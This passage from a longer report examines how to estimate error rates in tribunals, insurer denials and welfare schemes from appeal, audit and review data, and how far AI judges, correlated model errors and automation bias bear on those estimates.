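Across all types of dispute, people made 33 applications for judicial review in 2024/25, about 2% of final decisions. The annual report doesn't give the number of applications that succeeded, so nobody can calculate a reversal rate from it. It summarises four disputes, and courts did not uphold the tribunal's decision in two of them. With the summaries in the 2019/20 and 2022/23 reports, there are 12 disputes, and in five a court changed the decision at least in part or sent it back. These 12 disputes can't be used to estimate a success rate, because the tribunal chose which rulings to describe.

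In one of the five, a condominium corporation said that an owner had altered its unit without permission. The owner replied that the condominium council's president had approved the work. The tribunal decided the case on written submissions and ordered the owner to undo the alterations at its own expense. In 2024 the Supreme Court set that decision aside and sent the dispute back.

The judge objected mainly to the procedure. The case depended on whether the approval had been given, which the two sides flatly disputed, and neither had a lawyer. The tribunal should have considered whether it needed an oral hearing, even though nobody had asked for one. It had also missed a contradiction in the file. The owner's first response implied that it had made all the alterations, but the other evidence showed that a previous owner had made some. The judge held that the tribunal should have asked about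 this.

Courts don't require an oral hearing whenever people disagree. In another case, a contractor who had repaired a ceiling complained that his expert was never allowed into the house. The court upheld the tribunal's decision because the contractor hadn't asked for an inspection, and because requiring the tribunal to arrange one unprompted would conflict with its duty to be quick and cheap. The cases seem to differ in how much depended on the missing information and how obvious it was that the information was missing.

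A tribunal can also err by declining to decide. Canadian Lawyer's *B.C. Civil Resolution Tribunal’s decision in car accident case* describes a driver who disputed his insurer's finding that he was at fault. The tribunal declined to hear his case in 2020 because a related lawsuit would settle who was liable. But the insurer had said that the lawsuit wouldn't change its finding, so no one would have resolved his dispute. A court set aside the refusal. AI systems that route cases can make the same mistake, and a count of wrong decisions won't include it.

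### Parking fines, internet courts and deleted posts

The Traffic Penalty Tribunal hears appeals against penalties issued by more than 300 local authorities in Wales and in England outside London, and by several road-charging schemes. Appeals are free, and nearly 95% of appellants handle theirs entirely online. The case-management system is automated, but independent lawyers decide the appeals.

The Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026) reports 24,357 registered appeals. During the year, 7,152 appeals succeeded and 10,029 failed, a 42% success rate for motorists. The authority didn't contest 4,831 of the successful appeals. Excluding those and the 337 appeals that motorists withdrew, adjudicators found for the motorist in 19% of cases.

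The 19% covers only penalties that an authority thought worth defending, while the 42% also includes those it dropped, often because the motorist had produced new evidence, such as proof of having sold the car. As in the Mathews case, not every reversal indicates a mistake.

Few penalties reach the tribunal. The annual report gives no total for penalties issued, but Moran (2011), in *Traffic Penalty Tribunal publishes an appealing read*, reported 4,245,998 for 2009/10. If authorities issue at least that many today, fewer than 1% get that far. At one council, drivers informally challenged 25,095 penalties in 2024–25, according to Southend-on-Sea City Council's *Annual parking and enforcement report 2024*. The council cancelled 6,405 at that stage and 2,151 more after formal complaints. Only 54 cases went to the tribunal, where motorists won 24. The tribunal's outcomes therefore exclude more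 than 99% of the cancelled penalties.

China opened its first internet court in Hangzhou in 2017 and added others in Beijing and Guangzhou a year later. These courts hear disputes that arise online, such as those over shopping, loans and copyright. The parties file papers, submit evidence and attend hearings through a website. Software helps with documents and evidence, but judges decide the cases. China's Supreme People's Court reported in 2019 that the three courts had concluded 88,401 cases by that October and that 98% of first-instance cases had ended without an appeal. Chinese courts have also used this percentage to assess judges, which gives judges a reason to discourage appeals as well as to decide carefully.

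Social media platforms remove posts and suspend accounts in enormous numbers, many of them without human review. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a user can complain to the platform, which must not settle the complaint by automated means alone. The user can also go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The platform normally pays the body's fee if the user wins, but it doesn't have to follow the ruling. The European Commission reported that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

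| Body and period | Who made the challenged decision | Decisions | Share challenged | Share of challenges that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024/25 | Tribunal members | 1,598 | About 2% | Not published |
| Traffic Penalty Tribunal, 2025–26 | Local authorities and road-charging bodies, some using cameras | 4.2 million in 2009/10 | Probably under 1% | 42%, or 19% of those an adjudicator decided |
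| China's three internet courts, to October 2019 | Judges | 88,401 | About 2% | Not given with these figures |
| EU dispute bodies, first half of 2025 | Platforms, often by software alone | Billions a year | Far below 1% | 52% |

The rows measure different things. For British Columbia and China, the table counts challenges to the online body's own decisions. The British tribunal and the EU bodies review decisions by councils and platforms, respectively, so their figures describe those decisions. None of the percentages is an error rate, because people who challenge a decision are not a random sample of those it affects.

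Even the EU figure should be read cautiously as evidence of how often automated moderation is wrong. Platforms reverse some of their mistakes before a case reaches an outside body, which leaves the harder ones. Some users also win by default because the platform never sends the body the disputed post. We can safely conclude that automated moderation makes many mistakes that a person can recognise, but not that it is wrong half the time.

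The British figures include a similar case at the Dartford crossing east of London, where cameras read number plates and drivers who haven't paid receive a penalty by post. In 2025–26, 467 appeals against these penalties succeeded and 93 failed, and the authority had declined to contest 450 of the successful ones. Most of the other appeals ended in some other way, so this doesn't mean that five in six appellants won. For parking penalties, which officers usually issue in person, the authority conceded a much smaller share. The cameras may have read every plate correctly, since a driver can have a good defence that no camera could detect.

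### From an online process to a software decision

British Columbia's experience suggests that people can file, negotiate and argue small disputes through a website, and that courts will usually accept a decision based on written evidence. This mostly supports putting a tribunal online, which changes how evidence reaches the person who decides. It gives less support for replacing that person with software, which would change who weighs the evidence. An AI system could still help with the guided questions or with negotiation without any authority to decide, and more than half of disputes end before anyone has to rule on them.

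The tribunal's low rate of court challenges doesn't predict how often an AI system's decisions would be challenged. The rate comes from decisions by 18 legally trained members under a particular appeal system, and an AI system might make fewer mistakes or entirely different ones. A useful test, based on the condominium alterations case, would be to give the AI system a file in which the first form contradicts the later evidence and see whether it asks a question or simply decides.

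Mistakes would also spread faster if software decided disputes. In 2022 the tribunal ruled that an inflatable hot tub on a roof terrace counted as "patio furniture", partly because it was easy to move. Earlier tribunal decisions had used the same test. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading in 2024. Human tribunals can therefore repeat an error too, but this one closes only about 7,000 disputes a year. Software could apply a wrong rule to that many people in an afternoon, long before a court examined the first case. But its operator could also correct the rule everywhere at once and rerun the old cases, which no tribunal has the staff to do.

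The pressure to automate will probably grow. The average dispute took 150 days in 2022/23 and 277 days in 2024/25, an increase the tribunal blames on rising demand and too few staff. It had 8,044 open disputes in March 2025 and about 9,900 at the end of July 2026. Closing a dispute costs about $2,100, which is a lot when a claim can't exceed $5,000. Waiting harms the people in the queue, so a somewhat less accurate system that answered in a day might still leave many of them better off.

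Before letting software issue default decisions, a tribunal would need reliable proof of delivery and a free, simple way to reopen the case. These decisions look like the easiest to automate first because there is no defence to weigh. When one is cancelled, though, the usual reason is that the respondent never received the claim, which software couldn't detect from the case file.

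## Estimating errors when few people appeal

An appeal gives a second opinion on one decision. Most decisions are never appealed, and simple arithmetic shows that an operator can learn little about them from its appeal figures.

Suppose people appeal a share a of all decisions, and the appeal body reverses a share b of those. Assume for now that the appeal body is always right. The appealed decisions then contribute a × b to the error rate. The remaining decisions, a share of 1 − a, could contain no errors or nothing but errors, so the error rate lies between

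a × b and a × b + (1 − a)

If people appeal 1% of decisions and 60% of the appeals succeed, the error rate is between 0.6% and 99.6%. If only 10% of the appeals succeeded, the range would be 0.1% to 99.1%. Both ranges are equally wide because the width depends only on the share of decisions that people appeal.

To narrow the range without new evidence, the operator has to assume something about the people who didn't appeal. A mild assumption is that unchallenged decisions are wrong no more often than challenged ones, which caps the error rate at 60%. The range is still too wide to be useful for setting a threshold. With the earlier figures of $6 per review and a 60% catch rate, an error rate of 0.6% gives a stakes threshold of about $1,670, and an error rate of 60% gives about $17.

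### Who appeals

Many people don't know they can appeal. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the US health policy organisation KFF, cites a 2023 survey of insured adults. In that survey, 40% believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% weren't sure, and 9% thought they had no such right. Only one in ten of those who had a problem with their insurance in the previous year had filed a formal appeal.

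Others know their rights but can't wait for an appeal, or don't think the money is worth the trouble. A patient whose insurer refuses a $300 scan may pay for it herself or go without. Fear also deters people from appealing. In Britain, a disabled person who receives a partial award risks losing it on appeal, because the tribunal can lower an award as well as raise it. In Australia, some people who received automated welfare debt notices couldn't respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government passed some of the debts to private collectors, who had an incentive to mention how the government could enforce them.

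Some reasons for not appealing are less worrying than others. If people ignore an error because the sum is small, the loss is usually small as well. But illness, fear and ignorance of the right to appeal can hide errors of any size.

### What selection does to the figures

The optimistic account of appeals comes from *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995). People who lose a case often know something about whether the decision was wrong. If those with good grounds appeal more often than the rest, a legal system can correct mistakes while rehearing only a small share of its cases, which may be cheaper than taking more care over every first decision. This also explains why the law lets the losing party start an appeal instead of leaving the higher court to choose which cases to reopen.

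This filter can work well and still reveal little about the error rate. Consider two invented offices that each make 10,000 decisions.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 200 (2%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Appeals by people it wronged | 60 (30% of them) | 60 (3% of them) |
| Appeals by people it treated correctly | 98 (1% of them) | 98 (1.2% of them) |
| Reversal rate, if appeals are decided correctly | 38% | 38% |

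In both offices, wronged people are more likely to appeal than others. Each office receives 158 appeals and loses 60, so no one could tell from the appeal records that Office B makes ten times as many mistakes as Office A.

Shavell's filter depends on people recognising errors, which is hard when a decision comes without reasons. It also misses errors in a person's favour, such as the shop's wrongful refunds. Edward Schwartz raised another difficulty in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*. In Shavell's model only people with real grounds appeal, yet the judge infers nothing from the appeal itself. A judge who did could reverse every appealed decision without reading it, and then everyone would have a reason to appeal. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, defended the assumption that judges look only at what happened at trial. That assumption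 seems reasonable for courts, which have to justify a reversal. It fits a company's complaints desk less well, because paying anyone who complains may be cheaper than investigating.

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, explained why the cases that go to trial are mostly close ones. When both sides can see who would win, the defendant does better to pay a strong claim than to fund a trial, and the claimant does better to drop a weak one. Under certain conditions, the claimants' win rate at trial approaches 50% whatever share of all claims is sound, so it contains almost no information about the claims that never reached trial.

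The 50% figure is the weaker part of the theory. Lee and Klerman (2016) proved that it follows from the original assumptions, but their later review, *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, found that most other models of litigation and most of the evidence don't support it. The broader claim, that litigated cases are not a random sample of disputes, holds in nearly all the models and has strong empirical support. *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* found such selection across case types and judges, and estimated how much it depends on the legal standard, how predictable trials are and whether one side has more at stake.

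When a person challenges an agency or an insurer, one side usually has more at stake. The person may lose a year's income, while the agency loses only one case. But if a ruling would threaten thousands of similar decisions, the agency has a strong reason to give in early and avoid it. Many agencies also don't look closely at a decision until someone challenges it, so they never do the sorting of strong cases from weak ones that Priest and Klein had in mind.

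### Insurance denials and disability benefits

American health insurers publish some of the largest appeal records. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get their approval before treating a patient. The insurers refused all or part of 4.1 million requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The marketplace plans in the table are policies people buy for themselves through a federal website, and their figures cover bills for treatment already given.

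The table applies the formula to these records and two others. The nursing row comes from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) on short stays for nursing or therapy after a hospital visit. The British row comes from *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), statistics from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) on a benefit for disabled people.

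| Decisions | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage refusals, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Medicare Advantage refusals of skilled nursing stays, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Marketplace refusals, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% to 99.8% |
| First decisions on the British benefit, 2021–2025 | 7% | 65% of those a tribunal heard | About 4% to 97% |

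The 95% reversal rate for nursing stays may overstate how often the first decisions were wrong. As in the Mathews case, an appeal may succeed because it supplied missing evidence. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's public quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* suggests that an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to reverse its refusals. The formula's lower limit assumes that every reversal is correct, so it could be too high.

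KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 large insurers reversed 67% of appealed prior authorisation refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and 43% in marketplace plans. The rules on appeals probably explain part of this difference, since only Medicare Advantage has automatic outside review. Insurers must publish these percentages but not the number of appeals, so readers can't calculate even wide ranges like those in the table. An insurer that reports a 0% success rate for appeals may have rejected them all or received none.

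In Britain, a disabled person who disagrees with a benefit decision must ask the department to reconsider it before appealing. Claimants did so for 20% of the 3.6 million first decisions made from 2021 to 2025, and the department changed the award in 16% of the reconsiderations it completed. About a third of the people who completed this stage then appealed. The department changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing in 19% of appeals. Tribunals overturned 65% of the decisions they heard, and these overturned decisions made up 3% of all first decisions. Neither the 65% nor the 3% is the error rate, though a critic of the department could accurately quote the first and a defender the second.

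Appeals against the department's reviews of existing awards fit Priest and Klein's prediction poorly. The department conceded 45% of these appeals before a hearing, which should have removed the claimants' strongest cases, but tribunals still overturned its decision in 80% of the rest. Either the department is bad at recognising a losing case or claimants bring evidence to the hearing that it hadn't seen.

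Changes to the appeal process can also change the reversal rate, even if the original decisions are no different. In 2019 the department began contacting claimants during reconsideration to ask for more evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. This was mostly because the department had become better at gathering evidence, but someone who saw only that figure might have concluded that first decisions were getting worse.

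### One error repeated across many cases

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that the true error rate can lie at the top of the range. From 2015, the government used tax records to find welfare recipients who seemed to have under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held totals for six or twelve months, so the scheme spread each total evenly across the fortnights. A student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half. The scheme would average her earnings to A$500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights and conclude that she had hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefits, although she had correctly reported earning nothing in those months.

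In *Unraveling Robodebt* (University of Sydney, 2023), law professor Terry Carney says the Robodebt scheme raised 794,000 false and unlawful debts against about 526,000 people. The department's data showed that only 7% of recipients had steady fortnightly earnings. The tribunal that hears welfare appeals dealt with 0.05% of the debts. Even if it had cancelled all of them, its record would have been consistent with an error rate of 0.05%. By a legal standard, the rate was 100%, because no law allowed the government to establish a debt by averaging income. Some recipients may have owed money, but the calculation couldn't show it.

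A few appeals could still have exposed the problem, since the debts relied on the same averaging method and a ruling against it in one case applied to the others. Carney, who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five such rulings in March 2017. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme counted 424 cases in which the tribunal found averaging wrong for all or part of a debt, according to a minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

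The government didn't change the method. It never appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where the findings would have become public. Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* explains that the first tier hears cases in private and doesn't publish its decisions. When a recipient took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the government cancelled it shortly before the hearing, which left nothing to decide. It cancelled a second recipient's debt too, but refused to pay interest on money it had already collected. That case went ahead, and in November 2019 the court ruled the debt invalid. The government had delayed a public ruling for more than two years by giving up the cases it expected to lose.

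To estimate the errors here, someone had to read the tribunal's reasons and ask how many other debts depended on the same calculation. Counting reversals would not have been enough, even with an honest operator.

The roughly 74,000 fare-evasion convictions that England's chief magistrate declared void in 2024 also shared a single error. Train companies had brought the cases through the single justice procedure, which they had permission to use for breaches of railway byelaws but not for fare evasion under an Act of 1889. Since 2015, the procedure has let one magistrate, with a legal adviser, decide minor cases on paper and out of public view. The defendant receives a notice by post and has 21 days to plead. Most never reply, and the magistrate can then convict them on the prosecutor's written evidence.

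A passenger who knew she had travelled without a ticket had little reason to check whether the company could prosecute her on paper. Rereading the evidence in hundreds of files might not have revealed the mistake either, because many of the passengers probably had evaded the fare. Anyone who compared the charge with the list of permitted offences could have found the mistake in the first file.

### What a random audit adds

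In a random audit, an operator draws some decisions by lot and has someone decide them afresh, whether or not anyone complained. Suppose an office draws 300 decisions that nobody appealed, and the auditor finds six errors. The estimated error rate among unappealed decisions is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. (If the office repeated the audit many times, at least 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.)

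The office then adds the appealed decisions back in. With 1% of decisions appealed and 60% of those reversed, the overall estimate is

0.6% + 99% × 2% = 2.6%

and the interval runs from about 1.3% to 4.9%. Before the audit, the office knew only that the rate was between 0.6% and 99.6%. On the same assumptions as before, the stakes threshold now lies between about $200 and $770.

The precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on how many decisions the office makes. An office that makes a million decisions needs to audit no more files than one that makes 20,000. If the office audited 1,200 unappealed decisions and found 24 errors, the interval for their error rate would shrink to about 1.3% to 3.0%, so auditing four times as many files roughly halves the uncertainty.

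*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022) describes an audit by the US health inspector general of 500 refusals, drawn at random from those that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. After removing ineligible cases, the inspector general had 430, some of which were refusals to authorise treatment and others refusals to pay for treatment already given.

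| | Refused treatment | Refused payment |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that week | 12,273 | 160,378 |
| Share that met the coverage rules | 13% | 18% |
| Share that met the rules and that insurers reversed within three months | 3% | 6% |

Insurers had corrected only about a quarter of the wrongful refusals of treatment within three months. All the wrongful refusals in the sample that patients or doctors had appealed were reversed, as Shavell would predict, but the appeal process missed most of the errors.

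The audit also shows that a reversal rate can be a misleading estimate of the error rate. In an earlier inspection, the same office found that insurers had reversed about 75% of appealed refusals between 2014 and 2016. Although the years differ, using 75% as the error rate would have overestimated it several times over. Counting only corrected refusals would have underestimated it, giving 3% for treatment when the audit found 13%.

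Because the inspectors sampled only refusals, they learned nothing about wrongful approvals. Insurers refused about 5% of prior authorisation requests in 2018, so a sample of 300 drawn from all requests would have contained only about 15 refusals. It is better to sample refusals and approvals separately, then weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all decisions. The inspectors did something similar by separating the two kinds of refusal and grouping insurers by size.

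A targeted audit can't replace a random one. The agency that runs Medicare checks some refusals each year but doesn't calculate an error rate. The inspectors suggested that it focus on services with a history of wrongful refusals, which would probably uncover more errors for the same effort, but the resulting error rate would overstate how common errors are elsewhere. An operator with enough staff should do both kinds of audit and report the results separately.

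Auditing also corrects some errors directly. While preparing a file for the inspectors, one insurer found that its software had selected the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider and rejected a valid $108 claim. The same fault may have affected 163 other claims. The inspectors excluded reversals prompted by their own request from the 3% and 6% figures, because the insurers might never have made them otherwise.

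### Who audits, and by what standard

An operator's own staff can audit cheaply, but they have a reason to find few errors and may share the assumptions that caused them. The inspector general hired outside physicians and medical billing specialists, but they still depended on the insurers for the records and couldn't check whether anything was missing. Some errors can't be seen in a file, such as a default decision against someone who never received the claim, so auditors should also contact some of the people affected.

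Auditors should make their own decision before they see the original one, or they may just agree with it. The physicians in the Medicare audit couldn't do this fully, because they received only requests that insurers had refused. Mixing in some approved requests would have hidden the insurers' decisions.

The choice of standard can change the result as much as the choice of auditor. The inspectors asked whether each request met Medicare's coverage rules. One insurer had refused a CT scan because the patient hadn't first had an X-ray, although Medicare has no general rule requiring one. Officials at the agency that runs Medicare said insurers could add their own criteria if these were based on evidence and didn't contradict Medicare's rules. The inspectors therefore couldn't tell whether the agency would consider some of the refusals improper. Their 13% is the share of refused requests that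 ordinary Medicare would probably have approved, which may be larger than the share in which insurers broke the rules.

An office should settle such questions in writing before anyone opens a file, while nobody knows which answer would make its record look better. It should also note separately whether the outcome was wrong and whether the method was lawful, since many of the rail convictions would have been judged correct on outcome even though the method was unlawful in all of them.

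Like the shop's reviewer, an auditor can mistake correct decisions for wrong ones. If she does so 1% of the time, she would report about three errors that don't exist in a sample of 300, half of the six in the earlier example. A second auditor should therefore independently review the same files, or at least a random part of them.

Suppose the two auditors agree that four of the 300 decisions are wrong and disagree about another ten. The estimated error rate is 1.3% if the office counts only the agreed errors and 4.7% if it also counts the disputed cases. It could send the disputed cases to a panel, and if the panel found two of them wrong, the estimate would be 2%. The office should still publish the number of disputes, because ten disagreements among 300 cases suggest that its standard is unclear or that some decisions have more than one reasonable answer.

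The inspector general used a panel of three physicians, but mainly for cases in which the first physician thought the treatment necessary. If the first physician agreed with the insurer and didn't ask for a second opinion, nobody else reviewed the medical question. The panel could reverse a mistaken finding that the insurer had erred, but it had little chance to catch insurer errors the first physician had missed, so the 13% may be too low. Sending the panel a random sample of the cases in which the first physician sided with the insurer would have shown by how much.

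## How often AI decision-makers err and what human review catches

AI systems have so far made few legal decisions on their own, so there are few real decisions to audit. Researchers have instead given language models invented cases that human judges had already decided.

### Language models as judges

In *Judge AI* (2026, first posted in January 2025), Posner and Saran had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide an appeal based on a real war crimes trial. Two other researchers had given the same appeal to 31 US federal judges and later to 91 law students. Versions of the appeal differed in whether the convicted man seemed remorseful or contemptuous, and in whether an earlier ruling favoured upholding or overturning his conviction.

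When the earlier ruling favoured conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs, whether the defendant was contemptuous or remorseful. The judges upheld it every time for the contemptuous defendant but only 40% of the time for the remorseful one. The students, like the model, mostly followed the earlier ruling.

These figures show what influenced the decisions, not how often they were wrong, because the earlier ruling was persuasive but not binding and a judge could lawfully depart from it. Posner and Saran leave open whether following precedent so closely made the model a better or worse judge. GPT-4o also upheld convictions somewhat more often than the students did when the earlier ruling supported overturning them. If that tendency is real, it would be bad in a system that hears appeals, because it would leave trial courts' mistakes in place.

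The successor study, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), uses a case with a right answer. A passenger badly hurt in a car crash has sued the friend who was driving, and a court has valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law would cap that at $250,000 and Nebraska law wouldn't, so the judge must decide which state's law applies. A Wyoming court must use the law of the state where the crash happened. A South Dakota court must use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where the passenger and driver both lived.

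In the original experiment, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes each and gave the designated answer 52% of the time. GPT-5 gave it in all 200 runs, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. The only models that did worse than the judges were older ones without extended reasoning, and the difference was small.

The 52% figure probably understates how well the judges did. South Dakota's test leaves room for judgement, so a judge who chose the other state may have been using discretion the law gave her. Averaged across the versions of the case, judges gave the designated answer about 45% of the time under South Dakota's test and 77% under Wyoming's rule. Many also seem to have disliked the cap, since they chose Nebraska law 69% of the time, although it was the designated answer in only 54% of their cases. People could disagree about whether that preference is an error.

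Still, 77% is a poor score for applying a one-sentence rule. GPT-5 was clearly better at applying the stated law to settled facts. The judges and the model both received those facts as given, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would notice errors in a case file.

### Accuracy, consistency and calibration

GPT-5's 200 answers came from 25 runs on each of eight versions of one case. A perfect score on 200 unrelated cases would have shown, with 95% confidence, that the error rate was below about 1.5%. With eight unrelated cases, it would have shown only that the rate was below about 31%, and these eight were related. Posner and Saran similarly warn in *Judge AI* that repeated runs measure how stable one model is and shouldn't be treated as the opinions of many judges.

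The runs are better evidence of consistency, which earlier models often lacked. Posner and Saran cite a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 had to choose the winner of invented legal disputes. Even with randomness set to zero, some models gave different answers to the identical question in up to half of the disputes. Other researchers they cite found that small changes in wording could change a model's answer. A system can give the same answer each time a question is repeated but a different one when it is reworded. An operator should test for both, because two people with the same problem will describe it differently.

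Consistency is valuable because it means like cases are treated alike, but a consistent model isn't necessarily accurate. It could misread South Dakota law the same way every time.

Calibration alone doesn't show which decisions are wrong. A system is calibrated if it is right in 90% of the cases in which it states 90% confidence, and likewise at other confidence levels. Suppose the refund agent states 98% confidence on every claim and gets 98% of them right. It is calibrated, but the shop can't use its confidence to find the 20 bad decisions in every 1,000. To be useful for that, the agent's confidence has to be lower on the claims it gets wrong. Averages can hide this failure, as they did with GPT-5-mini's confidence on loan decisions. Asking a model the same question 25 times and counting the matching answers doesn't solve the problem either, because a model that misreads the question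 the same way every time would score 100%.

### Half the time and 99 times in 100

OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026. A decision-maker needs a different kind of reliability. Going from 46% to 99% would roughly double the success rate and cut failures from 54 in every 100 tasks to one.

Long tasks are harder to get right because one bad step can ruin the result. If a task has ten steps that succeed or fail independently, an agent that gets each step right 92.5% of the time completes about 46% of tasks. To complete 99%, it must get each step right 99.9% of the time, which requires a failure rate per step about 75 times lower.

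A high success rate is also harder to demonstrate, which is why METR gives no 99% horizon. About 100 tasks are enough to measure a success rate near 50% to within ten points, but showing that an agent fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 consecutive successes.

An agent that succeeds half the time can still be very useful to a researcher who can tell when it has failed. If the code doesn't run, she can try again, and three attempts, each with a 46% chance of success, give an 84% chance of at least one success. That figure assumes that failures are independent, but an agent that lacks some piece of knowledge will probably fail all three times. In a refund claim or custody dispute, three runs may also give three different answers, with nothing in them to show which one is right.

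### The same mistake in every file

Suppose 20 staff members decide 10,000 refund claims and each gets 2% wrong through scattered lapses. An AI agent takes over and also gets 2% wrong, but all its errors come from one misreading of the policy on opened phones. It still makes 200 errors, and it wrongly refuses a refund to everyone who returns an opened phone. When staff decided the claims, a customer who wrote in again would probably have reached someone who read the policy correctly.

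Having a second AI system check the first helps less when both tend to miss the same errors, a problem called correlated error. If two checkers each miss 40% of errors independently, only 16% get past both. If the second checker is a copy of the first and misses the same errors, 40% still get through.

A checker bought from another company may still make many of the same errors as the first system. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Operators should therefore measure how many of the first system's known errors the checker catches, rather than rely on the checker's overall accuracy.

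People make correlated errors too. The federal judges' apparent dislike of damage caps pushed many in the same direction, and a panel of three might well have shared it. But judges differ in training and temperament, and when one decides differently, the losing side can cite that decision. When a single model decides every case, there is no such disagreement to cite, and a mistake can last as long as Robodebt's did.

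An operator can correct a shared error everywhere at once, but only after someone finds it. The best place for the shop to look is in groups of similar claims. If a random audit found six errors, all involving opened phones, the auditor could stop counting errors and read the policy.

### What reviewers catch

The usual safeguard against errors of any kind is to have a person check the decision. The cost formula requires the share of wrong decisions that this person corrects, but operators rarely measure it. They more often report the override rate, which is the share of all decisions that reviewers changed. That rate can make review look more or less effective than it is.

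In Poland, job centres used software from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. That rate would have been reasonable if the software had been nearly perfect. By contrast, in a 2006 review of studies, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts from hospital software. Many of the alerts were trivial, so the high override rate didn't show that doctors were using good judgement on the important ones.

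Experiments can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated cockpit. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right and gauges that they knew were always right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

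| Reviewers | The error | Share who responded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students in a simulated cockpit | The aid failed to announce an event | 59% (97% for students with no aid) |
| The same students | The aid gave a wrong instruction | About 35% |
| Radiologists with little experience | Wrong rating | 20% |
| Radiologists with moderate experience | Wrong rating | 25% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Wrong rating | 46% |

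When the suggested rating was correct, all three groups of radiologists were right about 80% of the time. If the images with wrong suggestions were also harder to read, the suggestions explain only part of the drop in accuracy on those images. Even so, most of these specialists, doing their usual work, accepted most of the wrong suggestions. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

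If the shop's reviewer caught only 20% of errors, like the least experienced radiologists, the stakes threshold would rise from $500 to $1,500.

Catch rates also tend to fall as errors become rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in 100 did. The study tested visual search, not the review of written decisions, but a reviewer who has approved 200 good refunds in a row plausibly becomes more likely to miss a bad one too. If so, a catch rate measured in a pilot, when the system was making many mistakes, would overstate what the same reviewer catches a year later, when mistakes are rarer.

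Human reviewers do sometimes catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Software gives each report a risk score. A technical fault made it show some wrong scores, and the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and other records, so they knew things the score didn't reflect, whereas the radiologists had only the same image as the supposed AI.

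Nobody appears to have published the share of errors that people catch when they review legal decisions drafted by AI. It is also unclear what share physicians catch in their reviews for Utah's prescription pilots.

### Oversight that exists on paper

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government software. Green argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because they legitimise flawed systems by promising a safeguard that doesn't work, and let vendors and agencies shift the blame for a bad outcome to the clerk who approved it.

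The first half of the argument is an empirical claim, and whether it holds depends on the job. Allegheny's call workers did better than Green's general account predicts, and a reviewer with extra information and time may do well elsewhere. The second half seems right wherever nobody has measured the catch rate, since a reviewer who catches no errors satisfies a law requiring a human decision just as well as one who catches 60% of them. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the software at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public could review both before the system went live.

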